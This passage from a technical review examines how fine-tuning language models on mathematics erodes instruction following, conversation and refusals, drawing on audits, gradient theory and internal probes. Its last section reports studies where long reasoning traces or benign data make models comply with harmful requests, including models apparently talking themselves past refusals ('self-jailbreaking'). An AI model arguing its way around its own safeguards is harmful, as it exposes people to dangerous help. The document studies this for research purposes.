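Tang and colleagues themselves fine-tuned three chat models to estimate nutrients, using much more uniform data: 40,000 English meal descriptions, repeated for ten epochs. The models' average error fell by more than half, from 35.3 to 16.4, but they mostly stopped recognising messages unrelated to food.

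Every training prompt told the model to identify input unrelated to food and to reply in the language of the description. Every description was of a meal and written in English, so a model could stop following both instructions without increasing its training loss.

The nutrition models were trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which caused little forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' tool-use experiment. But the nutrition models received about three times as many updates, all on one format. A low learning rate evidently does not prevent forgetting when a model trains for a long time on uniform examples.

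The researchers inserted IFEval requests into the nutrition prompt where a meal description would normally go, then searched the replies for phrases such as "contributes about". A low score means only that a model treats a request as food when the prompt presents it as food. The same model might do better in a chat without that prompt.

### The transferability index

Huan and colleagues audited more than 20 reasoning models from several developers. They used four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning, and four tests they call non-reasoning: IFEval, CoQA, MC-TACO and HaluEval. To summarise how far gains in mathematics carried over, they defined a transferability index. It starts with the average relative change over the $n$ tests in a group. If a model scored $b_i$ on test $i$ before fine-tuning and $a_i$ afterwards, this average is

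$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i} - 1\right)$$

The index for non-reasoning tests divides their average change by the average change in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{non}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

If a model's mathematics scores improved, a positive index means that its other scores also rose, and a negative index means that they fell. The two SFT models from the team's controlled experiment illustrate this.

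| Relative change | Long traces | Direct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +300% | +23% |
| AIME 2025 | +298% | +40% |
| MATH, 500 problems | +41% | +28% |
| OlympiadBench | −10% | −19% |
| **Mathematics average** | **+157%** | **+18%** |
| CoQA | −83% | −47% |
| MC-TACO | −44% | −2% |
| IFEval | −39% | −40% |
| HaluEval | −94% | −91% |
| **Non-reasoning average** | **−65%** | **−45%** |
| **Index** | **−41** | **−250** |

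The index divides a model's loss outside mathematics by its gain in mathematics. The model trained on direct solutions lost less outside mathematics, but its index is six times as bad because its gain was much smaller. The index may help a developer choose between training recipes, but it doesn't show how well the resulting model converses.

The same problem affects the released models. S1.1-7B and OpenThinker3-7B both come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the non-reasoning tests, S1.1-7B lost an average of 55% and OpenThinker3-7B an average of 71%. Their IFEval scores fell from 80.0% to 40.2% and 41.4%, respectively. Despite its larger average loss, OpenThinker3-7B looks far better on the index, at −28 compared with −166 for S1.1-7B.

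Relative changes also exaggerate movements near zero. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RL. Most of that index comes from a rise in CoQA from 0.3 to 1.3, while IFEval fell from 30.7% to 28.9%. The parent model solved no AIME problems, so the formula is undefined for those tests, and the published figure matches a calculation that leaves them out. CoQA also accounts for almost nine-tenths of the RL model's average non-reasoning gain in the controlled experiment. It is more informative to look at the gain and the loss separately, in percentage points for each test.

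### Imitation and reinforcement learning in released models

Huan and colleagues found that the training method predicted the index more consistently than model size or family did. Most RL models had positive indices on the non-reasoning tests, and all the SFT models had negative ones.

However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting model. All six RL models began as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as chat models, which had more conversational ability to lose. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.4% on IFEval as a base model and 80.0% as a chat model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an SFT model that began as a base model, improved from 32.2% to 46.3%.

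A better comparison uses two versions of General-Reasoner, both made from Qwen3-14B-Base and aimed at the same broad collection of problems. The IFEval score fell from 69.2% to 31.7% in the SFT version and rose to 72.0% in the RL version. This supports the case for RL, although different teams made the two versions.

RL did not always preserve instruction following. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RL from a base model, scored 59.8% on IFEval, down from the base model's 83.8%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the base model's reported score is surprisingly high, above the 79.1% of Qwen's own chat version.

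Tang and colleagues checked 11 more RL models and found that the average IFEval score barely changed, from 42.8% before RL to 42.6% after. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 6.5. But the starting models had already been through SFT on long reasoning traces, and those with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 36.8%. The results show that RL added little further damage, but not that it would leave a good chat model undamaged.

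Some evidence suggests that RL also harms abilities that IFEval doesn't cover. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of perception and faithfulness in openly released reasoning models. The paper's own experiments used models that process images as well as text, so the finding may not apply fully to a text-only mathematics model.

### Following instructions while solving problems

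Unlike IFEval, MathIF tests whether a model still follows instructions when it has to work through a long calculation. Fu and colleagues added one, two or three instructions to each of 420 problems, which range from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. The instructions concern length, language, required words, punctuation, layout, or how the reply begins and ends, and a program can check them all. The stricter of MathIF's two scores counts a reply only if it follows every instruction.

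The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, did this for 50.7% of the problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a specialised mathematics model, did it for 9.1%. The researchers did not report the parent models' scores in this ranking, so it does not measure how much ability any model lost in fine-tuning. As a rough reference point, the ordinary chat models that Tang and colleagues used as parents averaged 50.1%.

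Fu and colleagues found that replies that were both correct and obedient were rarer than replies that were only one of the two, and they argue from this that models often sacrifice one for the other. But the same pattern can occur when the two abilities don't conflict. One of their models solved 36.4% of the problems and followed the instructions in 22.1%. If the two were unrelated, about 8% of its replies would be both correct and obedient, 28% would only be correct and 14% would only be obedient.

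Longer thinking went with worse instruction-following, but hard problems could cause both, so the researchers' interventions are better evidence than this correlation. They made a small model keep thinking by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop, and the more often they did this, the less well it followed instructions on grade-school problems. They also repeated the format instructions at the end of the thinking. Qwen3-32B's score for following every instruction then rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could therefore still follow many of the instructions it had missed, but had failed to apply them when they were given thousands of tokens earlier.

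Fu and colleagues also trained four base models on mathematics, by SFT on long traces and by RL. Obedience fell in every SFT run and, with the standard reward, in every RL run. Most changes were one or two points, within the statistical error for 420 problems. Qwen2.5-7B fell further, from 16.0% to 7.9% with SFT and to 10.5% with RL. Adding a small reward for enclosing the thinking in markers raised the RL score to 14.5%.

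### Counting answers lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from the largest of these audits, which covers nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 groups of questions. Most of the questions are multiple-choice and test knowledge or reasoning. They compared the answers one by one because a model can lose some knowledge and gain other knowledge while its average score stays the same. They defined forgetting as the share of all questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards.

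Lucky guesses would inflate this figure, so the researchers subtracted the forgetting expected from chance. With $k$ options per question and overall accuracies $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$, the correction is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}})$$

The fraction is the estimated share of questions that the model first got right by guessing, and the second factor is the chance that it later answers incorrectly. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.067 × 0.3, or two percentage points. The researchers calculated gains the same way for questions that changed from wrong to right.

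They call forgetting below 10% low and between 10% and 20% moderate, and most training pipelines fell in one of these ranges. For comparison, ordinary instruction tuning made Qwen2.5-7B lose 8.2% of answers and gain 11.0%. Further training of the resulting chat model on a small set of reasoning traces produced s1.1-7B, which lost 7.7% and gained 9.1%.

Some specialised mathematics models did much worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 21.4% of answers, and OpenMath2, with 8 billion parameters, lost 28.8%. OpenMath2's starting model had known about 54.5% of the answers after correction for guessing, so more than half of that knowledge no longer appeared in its replies. (The study groups OpenMath2 with models trained from chat models, but its starting scores are those of the base model Llama 3.1.)

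The form of the replies also accounts for part of this loss. Harmon and colleagues read the output of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found that the model often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Some programming models put the answer inside Python code, or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. Using a language model to extract the answers reduced the apparent forgetting in the worst cases but did not change the overall trends.

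Models trained on one or two domains forgot more than those trained on a broad mix, and small datasets caused little forgetting. Unlike Huan and colleagues, Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL. Most of their tests require a letter or a number as the answer, so they would miss many of the failures that lower an IFEval score.

### Why the audits disagree

Several models appear in more than one audit, so readers can see where the disagreement comes from. The first two models in this table come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the other three from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

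| Model | IFEval (Huan and colleagues) | MathIF, correct and obedient (Tang and colleagues) | Answers lost / gained (Harmon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 80.0% → 40.2% | not tested | 7.7% / 9.1% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 80.0% → 41.4% | 17.4% → 13.6% | 8.4% / 9.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 79.1% → 52.8% | 31.9% → 17.6% | 3.9% / 6.2% |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 79.1% → 45.5% | 31.9% → 20.2% | 2.9% / 5.3% |
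| LIMO (32B) | 79.1% → 75.9% | 31.9% → 22.9% | 2.6% / 6.2% |

Much of the disagreement about how much models forget comes from the choice of test. After fine-tuning, OpenThinker2-32B scored 34 points lower on IFEval, so an audit using that test could fairly report severe forgetting. An audit using questions about knowledge and reasoning could fairly report hardly any, because only 2.9% of the model's answers went from right to wrong and more went from wrong to right.

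Huan and colleagues also tested the released chat model Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode on and off. It scored 42.9% on IFEval with thinking and 90.5% without, and 2.6 on CoQA with thinking and 44.1 without. The weights were the same in both tests, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Either the scoring counted the thinking as part of the reply, or the model often failed to reach a reply within the length limit. Some of the losses the audit attributes to SFT may have the same cause, since most of its SFT models also think at length.

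The two audits report different CoQA results even for the same models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 8.1 and 9.4 in Huan and colleagues' audit, yet both are among the parent models that averaged 95.9 when Tang and colleagues used a model as the judge. Even the IFEval scores are not directly comparable, because Huan and colleagues counted each instruction a model followed, while Tang and colleagues counted only prompts in which it followed every instruction.

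The parent model affects how much ability there is to lose and how much of it survives fine-tuning. In the s1.1 family, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion parameters to 5.3% with 14 billion and 3.9% with 32 billion. Size helped less consistently on IFEval, where OpenThinker2 lost slightly more at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

The amount of training data explains the losses less well than it first appears to. LIMO and s1.1-32B share a parent and were both fine-tuned on small sets of reasoning traces, but LIMO lost three points on IFEval and s1.1-32B lost 26. At 7 billion parameters, s1.1 and OpenThinker3 had almost equal IFEval scores after fine-tuning, although OpenThinker3 was trained on far more data. The breadth of the data may matter more for knowledge. A programming model made from the same 7-billion-parameter parent lost 17.7% of its answers, about twice the share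 that OpenThinker3 lost.

### Limits of the design

Even two models fine-tuned from the same parent differ in their training problems, the source and length of the solutions, the number of epochs and the learning rate. LIMO's good retention of general ability could come from any of these. Comparing released models can identify a training recipe worth studying, but finding out why it works requires changing one part at a time.

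Comparisons of published models also probably miss training runs that went badly, because developers release models that do well on the tests they care about, and Tang and colleagues chose popular ones. The researchers concentrated on SFT because they expected it to cause more forgetting and wanted to test a remedy. Most of the models come from the Qwen family, and many of the parent models date from 2024. A newer chat model with more varied training might lose less conversational ability, or it might lose more because it starts with more.

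None of these four audits measured which replies people preferred or tested open conversation over several turns. CoQA comes closest to such a conversation, but its questions concern a fixed passage, and Tang and colleagues scored only the last answer in each dialogue. The audits give good evidence that many released mathematics models follow precise instructions less reliably than the models they were fine-tuned from, but much less evidence about whether they give worse advice, write duller letters or lose track of what a user said earlier.

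## Theory and measurements inside the models

Comparisons of released models show that mathematics training often changes replies to unrelated requests. Part of the reason is that the same weights produce every reply, so adjusting them for mathematics can change other replies too. This doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or merely stopped using it. To find out, researchers have measured models' outputs and internal activity, and have altered the weights to see which earlier behaviors return.

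### The effect of one update

Let $L_m$ be a model's loss on mathematics examples and $L_c$ its loss on conversations. The gradient $g_m$ lists how fast the mathematics loss rises as each weight increases, and $g_c$ does the same for conversation. A training step on mathematics moves the weights $\theta$ a short way against $g_m$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_m$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the step, so the conversation loss changes by

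$$L_c(\theta') - L_c(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_c \cdot g_m$$

The inner product $g_c \cdot g_m$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step that improves mathematics also improves conversation, and if it is negative, that step makes conversation worse.

The inner product is unlikely to be exactly zero, even for an email and a word problem. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified memory network in which an update for one prompt also moves the internal representation of every similar prompt, by an amount that grows with the similarity. In a chat model, the same markers surround every request, so even unrelated prompts have something in common.

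Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the first-order formula on five Qwen and LLaMA models. They trained each model on benchmark questions it had answered wrongly, then retested it on the questions it had answered correctly. Among those with a negative inner product, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. The difference was large in most of the other cases, but on medical questions the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model forgot 12.6% of the first group and 11.1% of the second. The old and new questions came from the same benchmark, so they probably competed more directly than mathematics and emails would.

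The size of the mathematics gradient matters as well as its direction. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proves an upper bound on the forgetting from one update. The bound's leading term is proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss on the current batch. Examples to which the model assigns low probability have higher loss, so the bound allows more forgetting. This fits the finding that on-policy training often preserves more, although an upper bound does not predict how much a model will forget.

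### Starting near a good solution

When a model already converses well, its conversation gradient should be close to zero, since no small change to the weights would help much. The first-order effect then almost disappears, and the next term in the approximation becomes important:

$$L_c(\theta') - L_c(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_c \cdot g_m + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_m^\top H_c\, g_m$$

The matrix $H_c$ describes the curvature of the conversation loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. At a minimum of this loss, the curvature term cannot be negative, so a small step in any direction either raises the loss or, where the loss is flat, leaves it about the same.

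Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, applied this approximation to a whole second round of training. If that training moves the weights by $\Delta w$, the loss on the first task rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the first task's loss and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest value in any direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction does about four times the damage.

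The balance between the two terms depends on how well the model learned the first task. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) measured this balance in small image classifiers trained on one task and then another. When forgetting was slow, the first-order term made up 25% to 35% of the two terms' combined size if the network had learned the first task well. In a network that had only half learned it, the share was 57%.

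This may help explain why base and chat models react differently to mathematics training. A base model is far from the best conversational solution, so its conversation gradient is large, and a training step on mathematics can happen to improve conversation too. Hewitt and colleagues' base models conversed better after training on GSM8K. A good chat model has little room to improve and more room to get worse. This is only a hypothesis for language models, because the experiments with base and chat models did not measure these gradients.

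### An illustration with one parameter

The following example is invented, and a real model would not behave so simply. Suppose a model has a single weight $x$, with these losses:

$$L_c = 5x^2 \qquad L_m = 0.5\,(x-1)^2$$

The conversation loss is lowest at $x=0$, where training starts, and the mathematics loss is lowest at $x=1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on mathematics moves $x$ to 0.1 and raises the conversation loss from 0 to 0.05. The conversation gradient is zero at the start, so this increase comes entirely from curvature. The second step moves $x$ to 0.19 and adds another 0.13 to the conversation loss. About 0.09 of that comes from the first-order term, because the conversation gradient is no longer zero.

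If training continues until it converges, the result depends on the weight given to conversation in the combined loss:

| Weight on conversation | Final $x$ | Conversation loss | Share of the possible mathematics gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.474 | 1.12 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.091 | 0.04 | 17% |

With a 10% weight on conversation, training minimises $0.9L_m + 0.1L_c$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.9(x-1)+x=0$, so $x=0.9/1.9$. This small weight prevents more than three-quarters of the damage to conversation because the conversation loss is ten times as steeply curved as the mathematics loss. It also reduces the mathematics gain by 28%.

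Real trade-offs can be much milder. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, adding conversations and code lowered GSM8K scores only slightly.

One reason may be the number of weights. With a single weight, every change that improves mathematics makes conversation worse. Suppose the model has a second weight $y$ that affects only mathematics, so that $L_m = 0.5(x+y-1)^2$. The solution $x=0$, $y=1$ is now perfect for both tasks. Training on mathematics alone doesn't reach it, because both weights move equally and end at 0.5, with a conversation loss of 1.25. Adding the conversation loss with any positive coefficient leads to the perfect solution, provided training runs to convergence. In a real model, a few conversation examples might similarly steer training towards a solution that preserves conversational ability, among many that are equally good for mathematics.

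In a related argument, Mirzadeh and colleagues note that their upper bound is exact with one weight, but that with many weights, two randomly chosen directions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. A second task is then unlikely to move the weights in the direction that harms the first task most, and many other directions may have little curvature. However, training does not move weights at random. In Yang and colleagues' models, the total inner product between old and new questions was negative on every benchmark for which they reported it, although a quarter to a half of the individual weights usually contributed positively.

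### Limits of the local formulas

Both formulas describe small movements and can fail over a full training run. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (Su and Zhang, 2026) builds a first-order model of how disturbances to the weights affect a language model's recall of particular facts. For small disturbances, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data. In the smallest language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, forgetting a fact required a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest used to check the first-order model.

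The curvature bound also guarantees nothing once the weights have moved a long way, as *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out. The paper still finds a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting in its experiments. The formulas therefore help explain why learning rate, starting point and added conversations matter, but a developer can't use them to predict how many IFEval points a model will lose.

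### How far outputs and hidden states move

Huan and colleagues measured how much their three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base changed during mathematics training. They first used KL divergence to compare each copy's next-token probabilities with the base model's. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.283 for the copy trained by SFT on direct solutions and 0.019 for the RL copy. On MATH problems, the values were 0.372 and 0.084, respectively.

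Each fine-tuned copy also wrote a reply, and every token in it was looked up in the base model's ranking. The average difference in rank was 10.6 places for the copy trained on direct solutions and 0.98 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning.

In the resignation email, the researchers counted 158 shifted tokens for the SFT copy, which was trained on long traces, and 14 for the RL copy. The RL copy wrote an ordinary resignation letter but repeated a sentence the user had told it to leave out. The SFT copy discussed whether the request or the email should come first, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens, and broke off while still planning.

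The two counts are hard to compare because the RL reply has roughly 300 tokens and the SFT reply about 4,000. If the counts cover the complete replies, about one token in 20 shifted in the RL reply and one in 25 in the SFT reply. The printed replies are better evidence of a problem than the counts are. A large count also does not necessarily mean a bad answer. On a word problem about the weights of imaginary creatures, 390 tokens shifted in the SFT copy's solution and 15 in the RL copy's, but both found the right answer.

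Finally, the researchers compared hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They reduced each state to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and measured how far the average position moved. The table shows this distance on the non-reasoning tests alongside the IFEval scores.

| Model | Starting model | Hidden-state shift | IFEval |
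|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct solutions | Qwen3-14B-Base | 113.7 | 69.2% → 41.4% |
| SFT on long traces | Qwen3-14B-Base | 38.2 | 69.2% → 42.3% |
| RL | Qwen3-14B-Base | 36.9 | 69.2% → 70.0% |
| Qwen's own chat model, thinking off | Qwen3-14B-Base | 129.8 | 69.2% → 90.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7.5 | 79.1% → 52.8% |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7.5 | 79.1% → 75.9% |

Huan and colleagues' own figures poorly fit their conclusion that RL preserves general ability because it keeps representations stable. Hidden states moved almost as far under RL as under SFT on long traces, but IFEval fell by 27 points only in the SFT model. They moved furthest in Qwen's own chat model, which followed instructions best. The two 32-billion-parameter models started from the same model and shifted by the same amount, but one lost 26 points and the other lost three.

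The output measurements separate RL from SFT more clearly, but they don't establish that drift causes the lower scores. SFT used a much higher learning rate, which could have caused both the larger drift and the lower scores. A model also has to change its outputs to improve, and KL divergence doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) similarly reports that a large divergence from the base model doesn't necessarily make a skill fragile. To show that drift causes the damage, researchers would have to reverse part of it and see whether the ability comes back.

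### Treating a request as the wrong task

A model could retain an ability and still perform badly because it treats a request as the wrong kind of task. Tang and colleagues describe answering in these terms. If $\theta$ now stands for a domain, such as nutrition or letter writing, the probability of reply $y$ to request $x$ is

$$\Pr(y\mid x)=\sum_{\theta}\Pr(y\mid x,\theta)\,\Pr(\theta\mid x)$$

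The first factor describes how the model replies within a domain, and the second is the probability that it assigns the request to that domain. Suppose a model produces a good letter 90% of the time when it treats a request as letter writing and 1% of the time when it treats it as mathematics. If fine-tuning lowers the probability that it treats the request as letter writing from 99% to 10%, good letters fall from 89% of replies to 10%, even though the model's ability to write letters, in the sense of the first factor, hasn't changed.

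These numbers are invented, and Tang and colleagues assume this structure in their theory instead of measuring it inside a model. The structure still fits their nutrition model well, because that model answered unrelated messages as if they were meal descriptions.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan ran an influential early test of this idea in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), which Palit and colleagues cite as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) examined the internal causes of forgetting in models trained on a sequence of instruction tasks. It used function vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that make a model carry out a particular task. The paper concludes that forgetting comes mainly from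 a change in which function a request activates, while the earlier functions survive. The amount of forgetting also varied greatly between models.

### Format specialisation

The form of the training answers can cause a similar failure. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, a 13-billion-parameter pretrained model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training answer was "True" or "False", and the model began to give these answers to other kinds of request. For example, it answered "True" when asked to summarise a news story about a Grand Prix. After 300 steps, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its replies to translation requests were too.

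To find out when the model learned the format, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the answers kept their form but no longer matched the sentences, then compared the gradients from the shuffled and real data. At the start of training, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1, so the model was mostly learning to answer "True" or "False" and hardly learning which answer was right. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2.

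In another experiment, the researchers first trained a small set of extra input values, called a soft prompt, to learn the format while the model's weights stayed fixed. They then trained the weights with the soft prompt in place and removed it for other tasks. The model lost much less of its ability on those tasks, which is stronger evidence than the timing alone that the format caused part of the loss.

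Mathematics solutions are more varied than two possible labels, so training on them should displace a model's other responses less completely. The stray number at the end of general replies from Hewitt and colleagues' model is a mild form of the same effect. A model that answers an email request with thousands of tokens of "Wait" and "Alternatively" may show a severe form.

### Fast suppression and slow erosion

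Newer experiments suggest that fine-tuning can suppress an ability long before erasing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol had several interchangeable forms. In one version, each symbol had six forms, and the researchers continued training on text that used only three of them. The model soon almost stopped producing the other three, but when they appeared in a prompt, it still predicted the right continuation. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

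The same thing happened in an eight-layer model that had learned English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its hidden states still distinguished real French sentences from shuffled ones until after step 100. When the researchers added French back to the training data, the model recovered immediately if erosion had not begun, and much less readily if it had. Tests on code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters showed the two stages only in limited cases.

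The two processes also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The time until suppression was proportional to $1/\eta$, and the time until erosion to $1/\eta^2$. Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to a steady push in one direction and erosion to accumulated random movement in the weights. Halving the learning rate doubles the time needed to suppress a behaviour but quadruples the time before the model loses the underlying ability. If this holds for large chat models, a low rate would allow more training on the new task before lasting damage begins.

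Palit and colleagues found that a suppressed ability can return even without training on old examples. They trained OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter language model, on new facts about invented people and tracked its recall of facts it had learned earlier. This recall collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts did not recover.

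The researchers traced the collapse to a shift shared by all the old facts. In each of the model's weight matrices, they removed the single direction that accounted for most of the change during fine-tuning. This restored recall of most of the old facts after either kind of training, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but the edited model remembered more old facts than the unedited one at the same new-fact accuracy. This is better causal evidence than a correlation with drift, although the experiment tested recall of facts in one small model, not conversation.

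Ren and colleagues saw a similar collapse and recovery when they trained base models on long mathematics traces. The cause may be different, since their models could have recovered just by learning to finish their reasoning.

### Separating erased from unused ability

The easiest test is to change the prompt. A researcher could add an example of a good email, repeat the instructions just before the reply, or supply the reply's first line. If the model then writes a good email, it still has the ability to do so. Fu and colleagues found evidence of this kind by repeating the format instructions after the thinking. Failure is less informative, because some other prompt might have worked.

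Retraining can reveal abilities that no prompt brings back. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) applied a recovery procedure to a model at many points while it learned a second task. Recovered performance on the first task was nearly 100% during the first 150 steps of the second and still 96% at the end. When training a model to imitate another has made it worse, brief training on its own earlier answers can also restore most of the lost performance. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* describes the reverse of the usual case. Mathematical ability seemed lost but returned after training on format alone.

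Such tests need a control, because a model might learn the ability from scratch. Dong and colleagues' smallest base model needed only about a thousand conversations to learn to converse, so a similar recovery in a damaged chat model would be weak evidence that its earlier ability had survived. A fair test would give the same few examples to the damaged model and to a base model never trained to converse, then compare how quickly each improves on other kinds of request. If the damaged model learned no faster, its earlier ability would probably be gone.

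Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from a model's hidden states. A probe might show that the hidden states still encode a request for lowercase letters while the model writes capitals. It can't show that the model can use that information, so the result is more convincing when an intervention such as Palit and colleagues' edit also restores the behaviour.

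Huan and colleagues report none of these tests on the model that failed to write the resignation email. An easy first check would be to write a subject line and greeting at the start of the model's reply and let it continue. If it then produced a normal email, the model could still write one, and the problem would be in how it begins a reply.

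## Tests of refusals, truthfulness and character

A model can write clear, polite replies that follow every instruction and still help with a crime, praise a wrong answer or invent a fact. Researchers test for these failures separately because IFEval and AlpacaEval largely miss them and may even make a model that seldom refuses look more helpful. The results depend heavily on whether the mathematics answers in the fine-tuning data are short or long, and correct or wrong.

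### Long reasoning traces and harmful requests

Ren and colleagues gave their models the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety test with 30 requests in each of ten prohibited categories. GPT-4.1 rated the final replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (complete help), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base, with the last column giving the share of replies in which the model seemed to talk itself into complying.

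| Training data | Successful attacks | Self-justification |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Short solutions | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Long traces with the same solutions | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The increase after training on short solutions was ten replies out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. Training on long traces added 101 successful attacks and also made Qwen3-8B-Base and InternLM2.5-20B-Base much more compliant. Since both datasets contain the same questions and final solutions, the added reasoning must account for the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the effect comes from the content of that reasoning or just from the much greater amount of text.

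The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long traces, a typical reply contained a warning, then an argument that the request might serve an educational purpose, and then harmful details with caveats. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on the traces makes a model keep trying to get past obstacles, and that its own tendency to refuse becomes one of them. They connect this with "self-jailbreaking", which other researchers described in reasoning models in 2025.

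The self-justification figures are less reliable than the attack rates. They come from a program that looks for certain kinds of phrase, such as educational framing or a legal caveat, and flags any reply whose reasoning contains more than two. Longer reasoning has more room for such phrases, and a reply can contain them and still end in a refusal. Self-justification and successful attacks rose together during training on long traces, with a correlation of 0.98 across checkpoints, but the correlation was slightly negative during training on short solutions.

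Greater competence could also raise the attack rate, because a model that tries to help but does it badly won't score a 5. This is unlikely to be the main cause, since the short solutions improved replies to ordinary requests more than the long traces did but barely changed the attack rate.

### Refusals in chat models

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of this training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary requests and replies, and both models then answered harmful requests more often. The increase varied across categories of harm.

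An early test with mathematics data gave a similar result. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a chat model on only 100 GSM8K examples could make it noticeably more harmful. The examples least similar to harmful training data did much less damage than randomly chosen ones and produced similar gains in usefulness.

A much larger experiment suggests that fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions usually does not affect refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on GSM8K, medical exam questions (MedQA), Alpaca, Dolly and a set of coding requests. They mostly used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples, and they repeated it with three random seeds. They measured how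 many of 288 harmful requests each model complied with. The table shows the five models in which the two kinds of data had clearly separate effects.

| Chat model | Before | After GSM8K or MedQA | After Alpaca, Dolly or coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 1.4–3.8% | 23.3–33.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 21.9–28.1% | 46.2–91.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 0.3–1.0% | 13.2–21.9% |
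| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–2.8% | 11.1–21.9% |

Fine-tuning on GSM8K clearly weakened refusals in only one of the eight models, OLMo-2-13B. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.0% by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on the seed.

General requests may do more damage because they resemble harmful ones in form. Alpaca's replies provide what the user asks for, so a model trained on them can learn to comply with any request. A word problem looks quite different from a request for help with a crime. This explanation fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that models adopted the GSM8K style mainly in replies to requests that resembled word problems, but it doesn't explain why OLMo was an exception.

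If this is right, a developer who mixes general conversations into mathematics data to preserve conversational ability could also weaken the model's refusals. The experiment doesn't test such mixtures, and the effect would probably depend on whether the added conversations include refusals.

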